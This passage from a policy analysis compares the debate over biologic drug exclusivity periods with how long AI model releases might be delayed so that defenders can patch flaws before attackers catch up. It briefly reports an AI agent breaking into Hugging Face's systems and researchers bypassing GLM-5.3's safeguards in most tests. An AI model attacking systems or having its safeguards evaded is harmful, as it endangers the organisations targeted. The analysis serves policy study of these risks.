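The bottom right-hand entry is "never" because investors who require 12 percent on an outlay of 100 want 12 a year for the use of their money. A company that earns only 12 a year can pay them that return but never recovers the original 100. Near that corner, small changes in the assumptions change the result so much that anyone who can choose the discount rate and the earnings within a plausible range can get almost any answer.

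### Grabowski's 13 to 16 years

Henry Grabowski, an economist at Duke University, applied this method to biologics in an article published in May 2008. He used earlier estimates that developing a biologic cost $1.24 billion to $1.33 billion, including the cost of failures and of tying up money for years. For sales, he constructed a portfolio of four products with peak yearly sales of $2 billion, $500 million, $250 million and $100 million. The spread matters because a few very successful drugs pay for all the others. He assumed that half of sales revenue would remain after production, marketing and administration costs.

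With a discount rate of 11.5 percent, the average product broke even 12.9 years after launch, compared with 16.2 years at 12.5 percent. The gap is this large partly because a biologic spends so long in development. If a company spends $100 ten years before launch, it has to recover the equivalent of $297 at launch under the lower rate and $325 under the higher one.

Grabowski concluded that biologics needed a "substantial" exclusivity period. That is reasonable, but a drug that takes 13 years to break even doesn't necessarily need 13 years without competition, because the company will keep selling it after biosimilars arrive, and those sales also help recover its investment.

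### Brill's seven years

Alex Brill, of the American Enterprise Institute, based his reply on this point. In a November 2008 white paper, he kept Grabowski's method but changed three assumptions. He lowered the discount rate to 10 percent and raised the share of revenue left after costs from 50 to 60 percent. He also assumed that biosimilars would take only 10 percent of the market in their first year, rising to 35 percent within four years, while prices would fall by 20 percent at first and eventually by 40 percent.

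Brill concluded that seven years of exclusivity would be enough. His average product broke even after about ten years, with no competition for the first seven and some competition for the last three. Grabowski's 13 to 16 years is also a break-even time, so it is comparable to Brill's ten years, not to the seven that people sometimes set beside it.

Suppose the company in the simple example, which spends 100 and earns 20 a year at a 10 percent discount rate, gets five years of exclusivity. If competition then cuts its earnings to 12 a year, it breaks even after about 9.1 years in total, so five years of exclusivity is enough. If competition cuts its earnings to 4 a year, it breaks even after about 43 years, and no investor would wait that long. The right length therefore depends heavily on what happens after exclusivity ends. Nobody knew that in 2008, because American biosimilars hardly existed.

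Grabowski and two colleagues replied within weeks. They found computational errors in Brill's treatment of prices and margins, and argued that his discount rate was far too low for small biotechnology firms, whose investors demand much higher returns. Brill had also taken his 60 percent margin from six of the industry's most profitable companies, and Amgen and Genentech made up 67 percent of the weighting. Grabowski and his colleagues also pointed out that the original estimate was conservative in some ways, because it left out the worst-selling fifth of products and the cost of new factories, which can exceed $250 million each.

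The criticism of the margin seems strong, since a few of the most successful firms don't represent a whole industry. The discount rate is harder to settle. A start-up with no products pays far more for capital than Amgen does, but large companies also develop biologics, and it isn't obvious whose costs the law should guarantee.

Both sides had sponsors with a stake in the answer. The brand-name industry's trade association helped fund Grabowski's work. The generic maker Teva paid for Brill's paper, as Zuhn (2008) reported, and for an earlier study by a Boston University economist who favoured a short period. This funding is a good reason to look closely at the assumptions, though it doesn't show that either estimate was wrong.

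### The Federal Trade Commission's objection

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, had less of a stake. Its June 2009 report, *Emerging Health Care Issues* (Wroblewski, Jex and colleagues, 2009), concluded that a 12- to 14-year exclusivity period was unnecessary. The FTC expected biosimilars to compete more like rival brands than like generics. It estimated that a biosimilar would take eight to ten years and $100 million to $200 million to develop, compared with three to five years and $1 million to $5 million for a generic. It expected only two or three companies to try to copy a given biologic, at prices 10 to 30 percent lower, and the original maker to keep 70 to 90 percent of its market share.

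If so, the original maker would keep earning large profits for years after its exclusivity ended. The commission's staff also found no evidence that rivals had designed around patents on biologics more often than patents on chemical drugs. They worried that a long guaranteed period might draw research money towards low-risk work on proven types of drug. They accepted that exclusivity might be justified for molecules that companies could not patent, but did not recommend a number of years.

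One weakness in this argument is that it also makes a long exclusivity period look less harmful. If biosimilars would lower prices by only 10 to 30 percent and win a small share of the market, patients and insurers lose less from each year without them. The report correctly points out that even 10 percent off a $48,000 drug is a lot of money, but the case against 12 years would have been stronger if biosimilars were as cheap as generics.

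Wroblewski and colleagues also rejected Grabowski's model as too imprecise to set any period. They wanted a model that weighed the benefits of competition against the drugs that companies might stop developing without longer protection. A break-even model shows when an average product has paid for itself, but not how many more drugs would be developed because of an extra year of exclusivity, or what patients would pay for them.

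The commission's staff ran an extended version of the model anyway, in which lower prices brought in more patients. Grabowski's team had reported that, with seven years of exclusivity, only Brill's combination of assumptions led to break-even in under 50 years. The staff reached nearly the opposite conclusion. With the same seven years, the company broke even under every set of assumptions except one. Brill (2009) quotes both results in *Biologics and Biosimilars*, his testimony to a House subcommittee.

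### Twelve years

The sponsors of the longer period were not persuaded. An aide told American Medical News (2009) that Eshoo was unconvinced by the report and did not regard the commission as an expert on drugs and biotechnology. The biotechnology industry called the report fundamentally flawed. In March 2010 Congress enacted 12 years of exclusivity as part of the Affordable Care Act and allowed biosimilar makers to apply for approval after four.

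The Kennedy bill already included the same 12 years, and the same four-year rule for applications, almost a year before Grabowski published his estimate. So the estimate was probably used more to defend the number than to choose it. The estimate may have helped make 12 years look moderate, since 12 fell just below the bottom of Grabowski's range, but 12 was also a natural compromise between BIO's 14 and the much shorter periods that generic makers wanted.

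The FTC report gives a political explanation for why exclusivity periods tend to be long. A few companies gain a great deal from each extra year and know it, while a very large number of patients and taxpayers each lose a little. The same imbalance could make the delay before open-weight release too long, since developers of hosted models gain from it, and the delay before public release too short.

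### Proposals to match length to value or cost

Recent proposals try to find a better basis for choosing the length. *Beyond the Pharmaceutical Patent Arms Race*, a 2026 paper by the Stanford scholars Durvasula and Ouellette, proposes letting companies give up patent protection in return for a single exclusivity period. Bills in Congress had already offered 15 years in such a trade, and one had 95 cosponsors in 2013. Scott Hemphill, who co-wrote the Hatch-Waxman study, objected at the time that companies would accept only if they expected less than 15 years of protection from their patents, so 15 years would become a minimum.

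To examine how long exclusivity should last, Durvasula and Ouellette compare four hypothetical drugs. Each has a 10 percent chance of reaching the market and would stay useful for 20 years. During exclusivity, society loses 30 percent of a drug's value because some patients can't afford it. A company develops a drug if the chance of success times the yearly profit times the years of exclusivity is at least equal to the cost. Drug A, with a cost of 300 and a yearly profit of 800, therefore needs at least 300 / (0.1 × 800) = 3.75 years of exclusivity.

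| Drug | Value to patients a year | Profit a year | Development cost | Shortest period that pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $8.5 billion | $800 million | $300 million | 3.75 years |
| B | $3.6 billion | $500 million | $600 million | 12 years |
| C | $500 million | $750 million | $200 million | 2.7 years |
| D | $200 million | $800 million | $400 million | 5 years |

Drug D is profitable to make but costs society more than it is worth, because it is barely better than existing treatments. Durvasula and Ouellette would keep such drugs out by requiring a minimum health benefit. For the other three, they compare periods of 5, 10, 15 and 20 years. Moving from 5 years to 10 only makes patients wait longer for cheap copies of A and C. Moving to 15 years brings in drug B, which is worth $4.98 billion after costs, while the longer wait for A and C costs $2.7 billion. Fifteen years is better than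 five for this group of drugs, though 12 would have been enough to bring in B.

This model comes much closer to what the FTC staff asked for, because it counts both the drugs gained and the patients who go without. But it has no discount rate, which was a major point of dispute in 2008. At a rate of 10 percent, drug B would never break even, because its expected profit is $50 million a year (0.1 × $500 million) and investors would want $60 million a year on their $600 million. The model is useful for showing which quantities matter, but the 15-year figure shouldn't be read as an estimate, as the two scholars make clear.

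In theory, a separate period for each drug would work even better, with 5 years for A and C and 15 for B, but the regulator would need to know each drug's costs and likely profits. Durvasula and Ouellette point out that a government with such good information could instead pay for the drug directly. As a practical starting point, they suggest either 12 years, which would match the period for biologics and roughly what chemical drugs get in practice, or a short period that companies could extend by producing evidence of benefit. They expect bargaining to determine the length more than calculation does, as it did in 1984 and 2010.

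In *AI in Pharmaceutical Research and Development*, a student note from Georgetown, Villarreal (2026) argues that AI is making drug research faster and cheaper and raising the success rate of trials. Villarreal therefore proposes that Congress create tiers of exclusivity, with shorter periods where AI has measurably reduced the burden. The break-even method supports the basic idea. If AI cut the outlay in the simple example from 100 to 70, the company would break even after about 4.5 years instead of 7.3. Measuring the gain from AI for each drug would be hard, since a company would lose protection by admitting to it. It would probably be easier to shorten the period for all new drugs as average costs fell.

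### What fails when the aim is safety

Cost recovery can't be used to set the length of an AI safety delay. Exclusivity brings a drug company money every month, so an economist can in principle work out when the company has recovered what it spent. The benefit of an AI delay is harm that doesn't happen, which is very hard to measure, so there is no similar total to track. A developer's own break-even date doesn't help either, because it has nothing to do with how long the public needs to prepare.

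Weighing the benefit of extra time against its harm still makes sense. Durvasula and Ouellette count what patients lose while a drug is expensive. A legislature could likewise estimate what people lose while they can't use a model, then judge whether another month of preparation is worth another month of that loss. To decide, it would need to know how much longer the defensive work will take, which a developer's accounts don't show.

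## How long an AI delay would have to last to be useful

A delay helps defenders only if they put protections in place before adversaries get the capability, whether from the restricted model's release or from another source. If a hospital uses early access to the model to find a flaw in March but installs the repair in September, it stays exposed until September. How long a delay must last to be useful therefore depends on how fast defenders and adversaries work, which varies a lot from one danger to another.

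### Who a restriction holds back

Daniel Commey models this race in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. In the model, a lab already has an AI system that could help both attackers and defenders, and it has four options. It can keep the system on its own servers or behind an approval process. It can give selected defenders the system first and publish the weights later. It can publish the weights at once with safeguards, or it can publish them at once with almost none.

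Commey divides the users into three groups. While the lab withholds its model, sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute, meaning another model, copy or method with roughly the same capability. They might steal the weights, distil the hosted model, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign release. Opportunistic adversaries mostly use whatever is easy to get. Ordinary defenders are the many software maintainers and organisations that protect their own systems, often with few resources.

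Nobody knows when a group will find a substitute, so Commey treats the date as random, with the same chance each week until the group finds one. The baseline rates are illustrative. Sophisticated adversaries find a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year, an average wait of about 1.05 years, and ordinary defenders at a rate of 0.70 a year, an average wait of about 1.43 years.

After a year of withholding, the chance that the adversaries have a substitute is 1 − e^(−0.95), or 61 percent. For the ordinary defenders it is 50 percent. Immediate release would have raised both figures to 100 percent, adding 39 points for the adversaries and 50 for the defenders. Commey also adds up the time each group has the capability, giving less weight to later time. With a discount rate r, a group that finds substitutes at rate s gets a fraction s/(s + r) of the access it would have had under immediate release.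 At Commey's discount rate of 0.35, that fraction is 73 percent for the adversaries and 67 percent for the defenders. Restriction gives sophisticated adversaries an access advantage over ordinary defenders if and only if they find substitutes faster.

Commey uses Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as an example of safeguards delaying a defender. After an AI agent broke into its systems in July 2026, the company's security team had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Safeguards on commercial hosted models blocked this work, so the team used an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, on its own machines.

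This does not mean that the lab should release its model. Opportunistic attackers rarely find substitutes, so immediate release gives them almost the whole capability at once. The model may also be much more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to adversaries as it is to defenders. Release still adds slightly more to the adversaries' capability than to the defenders' (0.68 against 0.61).

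The access advantage should matter less under an open-weight delay, because ordinary defenders can buy hosted access from the first day. It matters most under a public-release delay, when a small software company cannot lawfully use the model unless the company is on the approved list.

To compare the four options, Commey adds up the benefits of access, then subtracts the expected harm and a one-time penalty for releasing weights, which can't be taken back. In the baseline, the best option was to give selected defenders the model for 1.72 years and then publish the weights. Publishing at once with safeguards scored almost as well. Commey warns against reading 1.72 years as a recommendation, because it is close to the calculation's two-year maximum.

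Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of inputs. Immediate release with safeguards ranked first in 44 percent of them, a head start for selected defenders in 31 percent, controlled access in 18 percent and nearly unrestricted release in 7 percent. Controlled access ranked first in only 8 percent of cases when the inputs had narrower ranges, and in 32 percent when they had wider ones. So a legislature can't use the model to determine which policy is best, but can use it to see what the value of a delay depends on.

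### The chance of a head start

One of Commey's results is a formula for the chance that selected defenders finish in time. Let m be the yearly rate at which they get protection in place, s the yearly rate at which adversaries find a substitute, and L the length of the delay in years. Then:

chance of a head start = m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)L))

At each moment t during the delay, defenders finish with probability density m·e^(−mt), and the chance that adversaries still have no substitute is e^(−st). Integrating the product of these two terms from t = 0 to t = L gives the formula. The fraction m/(m + s) is the chance that defenders would finish before adversaries if the delay never ended. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the delay ends.

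Suppose defenders need six months on average, so m = 2. This assumed rate is slightly slower than the 2.5 in Commey's baseline. With s = 0.95 and a six-month delay, m/(m + s) is 0.678 and the bracket is 1 − e^(−1.475), or 0.771. The chance of a head start is therefore 0.678 × 0.771, or 52 percent. The table shows other delay lengths and two cases where adversaries find a substitute in six months on average (s = 2). In the last column, defenders need only two months on average (m = 6).

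| Length of delay | m = 2, s = 0.95 | m = 2, s = 2 | m = 6, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15% | 14% | 36% |
| 3 months | 35% | 32% | 65% |
| 6 months | 52% | 43% | 74% |
| 1 year | 64% | 49% | 75% |
| No end | 68% | 50% | 75% |

Leading open-weight models trail closed ones by about six months, though this gap is only a rough guide to s. Some adversaries could steal a model much sooner, and others would need months to put an open model to use.

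With a 30-day delay, the adversaries' speed hardly matters because they rarely find a substitute in a month. The defenders' speed limits the benefit, and tripling that speed more than doubles the chance of success. With a long delay, the adversaries' speed caps the chance of success, however much time is added. Commey gives an extreme example with m = 0.5 and s = 4, where a delay succeeds 11 percent of the time whether it lasts a year or forever.

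Defenders can have an even chance of a head start only if they are faster than the adversaries on average. Reaching an even chance takes a delay of about 5.4 months in the first column of the table and about 50 days in the last column. No delay is long enough in the middle column.

The formula probably overstates the benefit of short delays. It assumes defenders are as likely to finish in the first week as in any later one, but most defensive work has stages. If the six months consisted of two consecutive three-month stages, the chance of a head start in 30 days would fall from 15 to about 4 percent. The figure for a full year would barely change, from 64 to 63 percent.

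Commey also simplifies by treating the adversaries' search as steady and independent of the defenders' work, which rules out a single event, such as a strong foreign release, that would give everyone the capability on the same day. The formula treats a substitute as either adequate or useless, and it leaves out patches that don't work, slow installation in some places and leaks from the selected defenders. Most of these omissions make the results look too good. But the formula makes them look worse by counting a defender who finishes a day after the adversaries find a substitute as a failure, even though that defender is safe from then on.

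### A game between patches and exploits

Commey's formula uses a single number to represent everything defenders do. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models defenders' work in more detail. In its game, a lab decides how long to withhold a new model from attackers, and then a defender and an attacker race over a few software flaws.

Each round lasts a week. The defender has to detect a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. The nine-week figure comes from industry data in which software companies took an average of 63 days to fix a flaw. The attacker only has to detect the flaw and build an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also study it to see what it fixes. The chance that an attempt at any step succeeds depends on the player's AI model. During the delay,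 the defender has the new model and the attacker has the previous one.

Nobody has measured these probabilities. Landolt and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.1, play the roles of five security experts and estimate them from benchmark results. The estimated chance of building an exploit in a given week rose from 14 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 to 26 percent for the later Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos that Anthropic gave to selected organisations. The estimated chance of writing a patch rose less, from 24 to 31 percent.

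These estimates show why a delay helps in the game. If both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker needs about seven weeks on average to have a working exploit for a single flaw, and the defender needs about ten weeks to ship a patch. An attacker who has only Opus 4.6 needs nearly twelve weeks. The delay therefore turns the defender's deficit of about three weeks into a lead of one or two. When both sides instead had the same model, improving it from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview made attacks about a quarter more frequent and left the defender hardly better off.

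The team studied four model upgrades and drew 150 random sets of probabilities for each, to reflect disagreement among the simulated experts. Giving the defender the new model first was the best choice in 80 to 95 percent of draws, with median delays of 11 to 25 weeks. For the upgrade from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best delay was about 12 weeks with one flaw and 24 weeks with two. Anthropic's selected partners had about two months with the model before its public release. In that time, the browser maker Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox, about ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6, so a well-organised company can evidently do a lot in two months.

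The figure of 80 to 95 percent is less reassuring than it looks, because it covers only uncertainty in the probabilities, and the five experts were the same language model in different roles, so they may share its mistakes. It doesn't cover uncertainty in the cost of delay. Landolt and colleagues couldn't measure that cost, so they set it at a level where an intermediate delay was best in a trial version of the game. For the Mythos upgrade, some delay was still best at every cost they tried, but the best length changed with the cost, so the number of weeks means little by itself.

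A bigger problem is that attackers in this game have only the older model until the lab releases the new one, whereas Commey's adversaries may get an equivalent of the new model at any time. If rivals catch up within months, the best delay is probably shorter than in the game.

### Deadlines for fixing software flaws

The software industry already uses a fixed delay. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program commonly tells the vendor privately and publishes the details after a set period, typically 90 days with a possible 30-day extension. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) studies how long this period should be. The best deadline is long enough for the vendor to write a patch but short enough to make it hurry. Without a deadline, a vendor can put the work off, since much of the harm from an attack falls on its customers.

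Commey's formula treats the defenders' speed as fixed, but a longer delay may make them slower. If extending a delay from six months to a year led defenders to take a year on average instead of six months, the chance of a head start would fall from 52 to 44 percent (with s = 0.95). The longer delay would then be worse even before counting its other drawbacks.

A deadline may put less pressure on defenders under an AI delay than it does in vulnerability disclosure. A vendor that misses a disclosure deadline has one known flaw and many annoyed customers. During an AI delay, thousands of hospitals, utilities and small software projects would each have to look for their own flaws, and nobody would notice which of them did nothing. A published end date would still help a little, which is one advantage of a fixed delay over one that lasts until officials feel ready.

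AI is also weakening the conditions that make disclosure periods work. Landolt and colleagues list three: attackers don't already know about the flaw, the vendor can patch it before attackers find it, and users can install the patch before attackers turn it into an exploit. Turning a patch into an exploit used to take days or weeks and can now take hours.

T. J. Canann's *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2019) uses a model to argue that disclosing a flaw can be the best policy only when attackers can easily search for flaws the vendor doesn't know about. They will then attack whether or not anyone publishes, so secrecy protects very little. AI makes the search much easier. For hacking tools, this favours a short delay followed by wide access, provided that people install their updates.

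### Why biological defence takes longer

In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, Amodei doubted that wide access to AI would necessarily help defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would be "a multi-year operational task in the best case". He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and deliver Covid vaccines.

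The Covid example is slightly more encouraging. US regulators authorised the first vaccine in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. But manufacturers needed much longer to make enough doses for the world, and scientists couldn't start on the vaccine until they had the genome. A software company can repair a flaw before anyone attacks it, but nobody can make a specific vaccine against a virus that hasn't been designed yet. Early access to an AI model would also help less in biology than in software, because much of the time goes into clinical trials, manufacturing and distribution.

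Suppose biological defence takes three years on average (m = 1/3) and adversaries find a substitute in six months on average (s = 2). A one-year delay then gives defenders a 13 percent chance of a head start, and a permanent delay raises it only to 14 percent. These numbers are too high, because the formula allows for a small chance that a three-year programme finishes in its first month.

Some biological defences take much less time than vaccines. Companies that sell synthetic DNA could probably tighten their screening of orders within months, and governments can buy protective equipment without knowing which virus to expect. Software, meanwhile, is not always quick to repair. A browser can update itself overnight, but a power company may be unable to shut down its control systems to install a patch.

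Amodei wants tests before release to determine whether attackers or defenders would gain more from a model. That would be better than assuming the answer, but tests can only measure what the model can do. The length of a delay also depends on how much time a country needs to stockpile masks.

### What people lose by waiting

Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation set out the developers' objection to delays in *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post published on 26 June during the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Ball argues that developers recover a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink, so "every week of delay is eating into the narrow window". He adds that nobody is building $100 billion data centres to serve only the hundred or so companies that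 the government might approve.

Ball had a stake in the matter. He discussed his new job at OpenAI in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, and by September he was the company's head of strategic futures, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). His argument may still be right, but its strength depends on who has to wait.

Suppose a model earns its money evenly over six months, until rivals release something better. If one developer has to wait 30 days while its rivals don't, it loses about a sixth of that income, and a 90-day delay costs it half. If all developers have to wait equally long, each still gets its six months, because its rivals' better models also come out later. The main cost is then the return that investors could have earned on their money during the delay. At 10 percent a year, this is about 0.8 percent of the training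 cost for a 30-day delay and 5 percent for six months. Ball's argument is therefore strong against restrictions on particular companies, like those of June, and against a rule that foreign rivals can ignore, but much weaker against a delay that binds everyone.

Thompson (2026) argues in *Frontier Overhangs* that slowing down would be strategically useful to leading labs, even if their concern about safety is sincere. But Thompson is discussing slower development, which postpones spending as well as sales, whereas a public-release delay postpones only sales.

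A delay would also hurt users, because scientists, doctors and programmers would spend those months working with a weaker model than they could have had. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, its users noticed immediately, and Ball complained to The Cognitive Revolution that "your AI literally became dumber in the last week". A delay before release would cause the same kind of loss, but fewer people would complain because they would not have used the better model yet.

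A mandatory delay might also make the product worse. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, models two developers racing to release first. Suppose that without a delay they would release after 12 months of work. If the law makes them wait three months after declaring a system finished, they declare it finished after nine. The system comes out on the same day, but with three months less work. Qi finds that a minimum quality standard would do better than a mandatory delay.

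This preliminary result depends on two doubtful assumptions. Qi first assumes that all development stops when the developer declares the model finished. A law could avoid much of this problem by letting developers improve their safeguards during the delay. Qi also assumes that a better model does less harm, which is reasonable for an unreliable chatbot, but a hacking tool becomes more dangerous as it gets better.

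### Different lengths for different dangers

Each extra month of delay raises the chance of a head start by less than the month before. With m = 2 and s = 0.95, the first three months add 35 percentage points, the next three add 17, and the following six add only 12. The downsides of each extra month don't shrink in the same way, so at some point they outweigh the benefit.

If a head start is worth V and each year of delay costs C, the benefit of waiting slightly longer equals its cost when m·V·e^(−(m + s)L) = C. The best length is therefore:

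L = ln(mV/C)/(m + s)

If mV is smaller than C, the best length is zero. The table uses s = 2 throughout and assumed times for three kinds of defence. The third column assumes that the benefit of a head start equals the harm from two years of delay (V/C = 2), and the last column assumes that it equals the harm from twenty years (V/C = 20).

| Defence | Average time needed | Best delay, V/C = 2 | Best delay, V/C = 20 |
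|---|---|---|---|
| Patches for software that updates itself | 2 months | 3.7 months | 7 months |
| Patches for systems that are hard to update | 6 months | 4.2 months | 11 months |
| Vaccines and other slow biological defences | 3 years | None | 10 months |

The slowest defence doesn't get the longest delay in either column. Defenders who need three years will almost certainly lose the race, so there is little point in waiting for them unless a head start would be extremely valuable. It might be, since a pandemic could be far worse than a wave of hacking, but even the ten-month delay in the last column gives them only a 12 percent chance of success.

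The calculation leaves out the value of postponing an attack that defenders are not ready for. For biology, this may be the main reason to have a delay, and it could justify a longer one. But the delay stops helping, at least against sophisticated adversaries, once they find a substitute.

No single length of delay works well for all capabilities. For hacking, three to six months looks reasonable on these assumptions, while 30 days is enough only for defenders who already respond quickly. For biology, a delay of similar length would be too short to develop new vaccines. A legislature would have to justify a biology delay as a way to postpone the risk, or as time for quicker measures such as DNA screening.

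Better data could change these lengths considerably. Commey lists six unmeasured quantities that a real decision would need, including how long defenders take to get from model access to working protection. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for AI-assisted reports of software flaws, but gave no figures for how long repairs take. Publishing those figures would probably help more than another model of the delay. Commey would tie release to milestones such as tested patches. A law could combine this with a fixed delay by setting a maximum length and ending the delay early if defenders meet the milestones.

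Separate delays for hacking and biology would be hard to apply to a single model that is good at both. A developer that hosts the model could offer help with security work after a few months and keep blocking dangerous biological requests, much as Anthropic blocked certain requests when it released Fable 5. With open weights, users can remove such a block, so the longest delay would have to apply to the whole model.

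## Whether rival and foreign models would end the delay early

Drug exclusivity works because every copy needs a regulator's approval in each country where its maker wants to sell it. An Indian company may already sell a cheap copy at home, but it can't lawfully sell that copy in the United States until the FDA approves it. A country that wants a long exclusivity period therefore doesn't need its neighbours to adopt one.

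Drug exclusivity only stops copies, so a different drug for the same disease doesn't defeat it. Competitors may sell such a drug, but they have to put it through years of trials first. When the FDA approved the cholesterol drug Lipitor in 1996, American doctors could already prescribe four similar drugs. An AI delay is much easier to defeat, because it loses most of its value once anyone publishes a model with roughly the same capability, even if that model isn't a copy, and no official has to approve the model before people download it.

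The closest American equivalent of the FDA's power over copies would be a ban on Chinese models. In July 2026, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reported signs that the administration might impose one. Officials had also considered putting Chinese AI labs on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would cut off American users without a licence. A ban would probably work on large American companies, because they have a lot to lose. But it wouldn't stop a criminal from downloading a model, and it wouldn't bind attackers abroad. It could also hurt defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, to investigate its break-in that month, and under a ban it might have needed a licence first.

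### Routes to a substitute

A rival can develop the same capability independently. The most important case so far is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August 2026. Like Mythos Preview, it can build a complete cyber exploit without human help. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that the simplest explanation for this success is that Z.ai is very good at its work, since it published its first GLM model in March 2021, well before ChatGPT. Baptista and Chen report that the company says it built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and trained it on longer and more varied tasks. If that is true, a large gain in hacking ability came without a new round of pretraining, and a government that watched only for huge new training runs abroad would have missed it.

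Some developers may not need a new model to catch up. In June the Chinese security firm 360 said it had matched Mythos by combining AI models with security data and automated tools. Foreign labs may also have better models than they publish, as Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. The same article quotes the chief executive of an AI security firm who doubts that China has the chips and data to compete at the frontier. A shortage of either would slow Chinese labs, but they would only need to catch up to defeat the delay, and that takes much less computing power than leading.

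Distillation is faster when it works, because the copying lab can learn from another model's answers instead of discovering everything itself. *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in an April memo, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign companies, mainly in China, of distilling American models. By July, officials were accusing the company Moonshot of copying Fable. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that officials distinguish between ordinary distillation, which makes smaller and cheaper models, and covert copying on an industrial scale, which they call theft.

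It isn't clear how much of Moonshot's progress came from copying Fable. The company launched its model Kimi K3 on 16 July. By then, Fable 5 had been public for a total of only about 18 days because it had been withdrawn in June, so either the copying was very quick or it contributed only a small part of the model. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's.

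The April memo also said that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) replied that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always held, citing GLM-5.1's hacking ability as an example. Kimi K3 fits the memo's claim better. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. If a hosted model refuses to write exploits, a lab distilling it gets few exploits to train on, so distillation may spread general ability faster than dangerous skills.

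A public-release delay would limit distillation by cutting off most of the answers that a rival could copy, whereas under an open-weight delay the developer would sell those answers from the first day. Developers already hide their models' step-by-step reasoning to make copying harder, and Anthropic blocks customers in China, but these measures haven't visibly widened the gap.

Someone who steals a model's weights immediately has an exact copy. A foreign intelligence service would have good reason to keep a stolen model secret, so most attackers still wouldn't have it. Leaks by approved users are worse because they can give the model to many more attackers. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to selected researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. During a delay, letting partners use a model on the developer's servers is much safer than sending them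 the weights.

Less capable attackers mostly have to wait until somebody publishes a strong model. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it delayed releasing the weights by only two weeks, to finish safety checks, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The published model's safeguards were weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past them with simple techniques in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but government testers have reported similar results for other Chinese models, including Kimi K3, which did not refuse to help them with attacks.

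### How far behind open models are

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) produced the July estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the two ends of this range come from different tests. One test had 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level, and each model got five attempts at each. On these tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

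In the other test, models had to attack simulated computer networks from start to finish. One network, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has few such networks. The networks also have no active defenders, so the test is more useful for comparing the models than for judging what either could do to a well-run company.

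The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one cybersecurity score. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a score of 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, therefore puts the gap for open-weight models at six to seven months.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used a general index of ability instead. On 3 December, Raschka found that the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. For Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, the gap was 177 days.

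| Estimate | Open model | Closed model at a similar level | Gap | Counted up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months | The open model's release, June 2026 |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months | The open model's release, June 2026 |
| Epoch AI, hacking score | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |
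| Raschka, general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Fable 5.1 | 93 days | 3 December 2026 |
| Raschka, general ability | Amazon Ergo | Fable 5 | 177 days | 3 December 2026 |

The estimates differ partly because they use different end dates. AISI counts up to the day the open model came out, while Epoch AI appears to count up to October, when GLM-5.3 was already about two months old. If Epoch AI had counted up to the August launch, its gap would have been four to five months, close to AISI's lower figure. Raschka gives both versions. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap then grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared.

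A legislator should use the gap at release, because it measures how long the closed model was ahead before anyone could download an equivalent. The gap on a given day in December mostly measures how long people have been waiting for the next open model.

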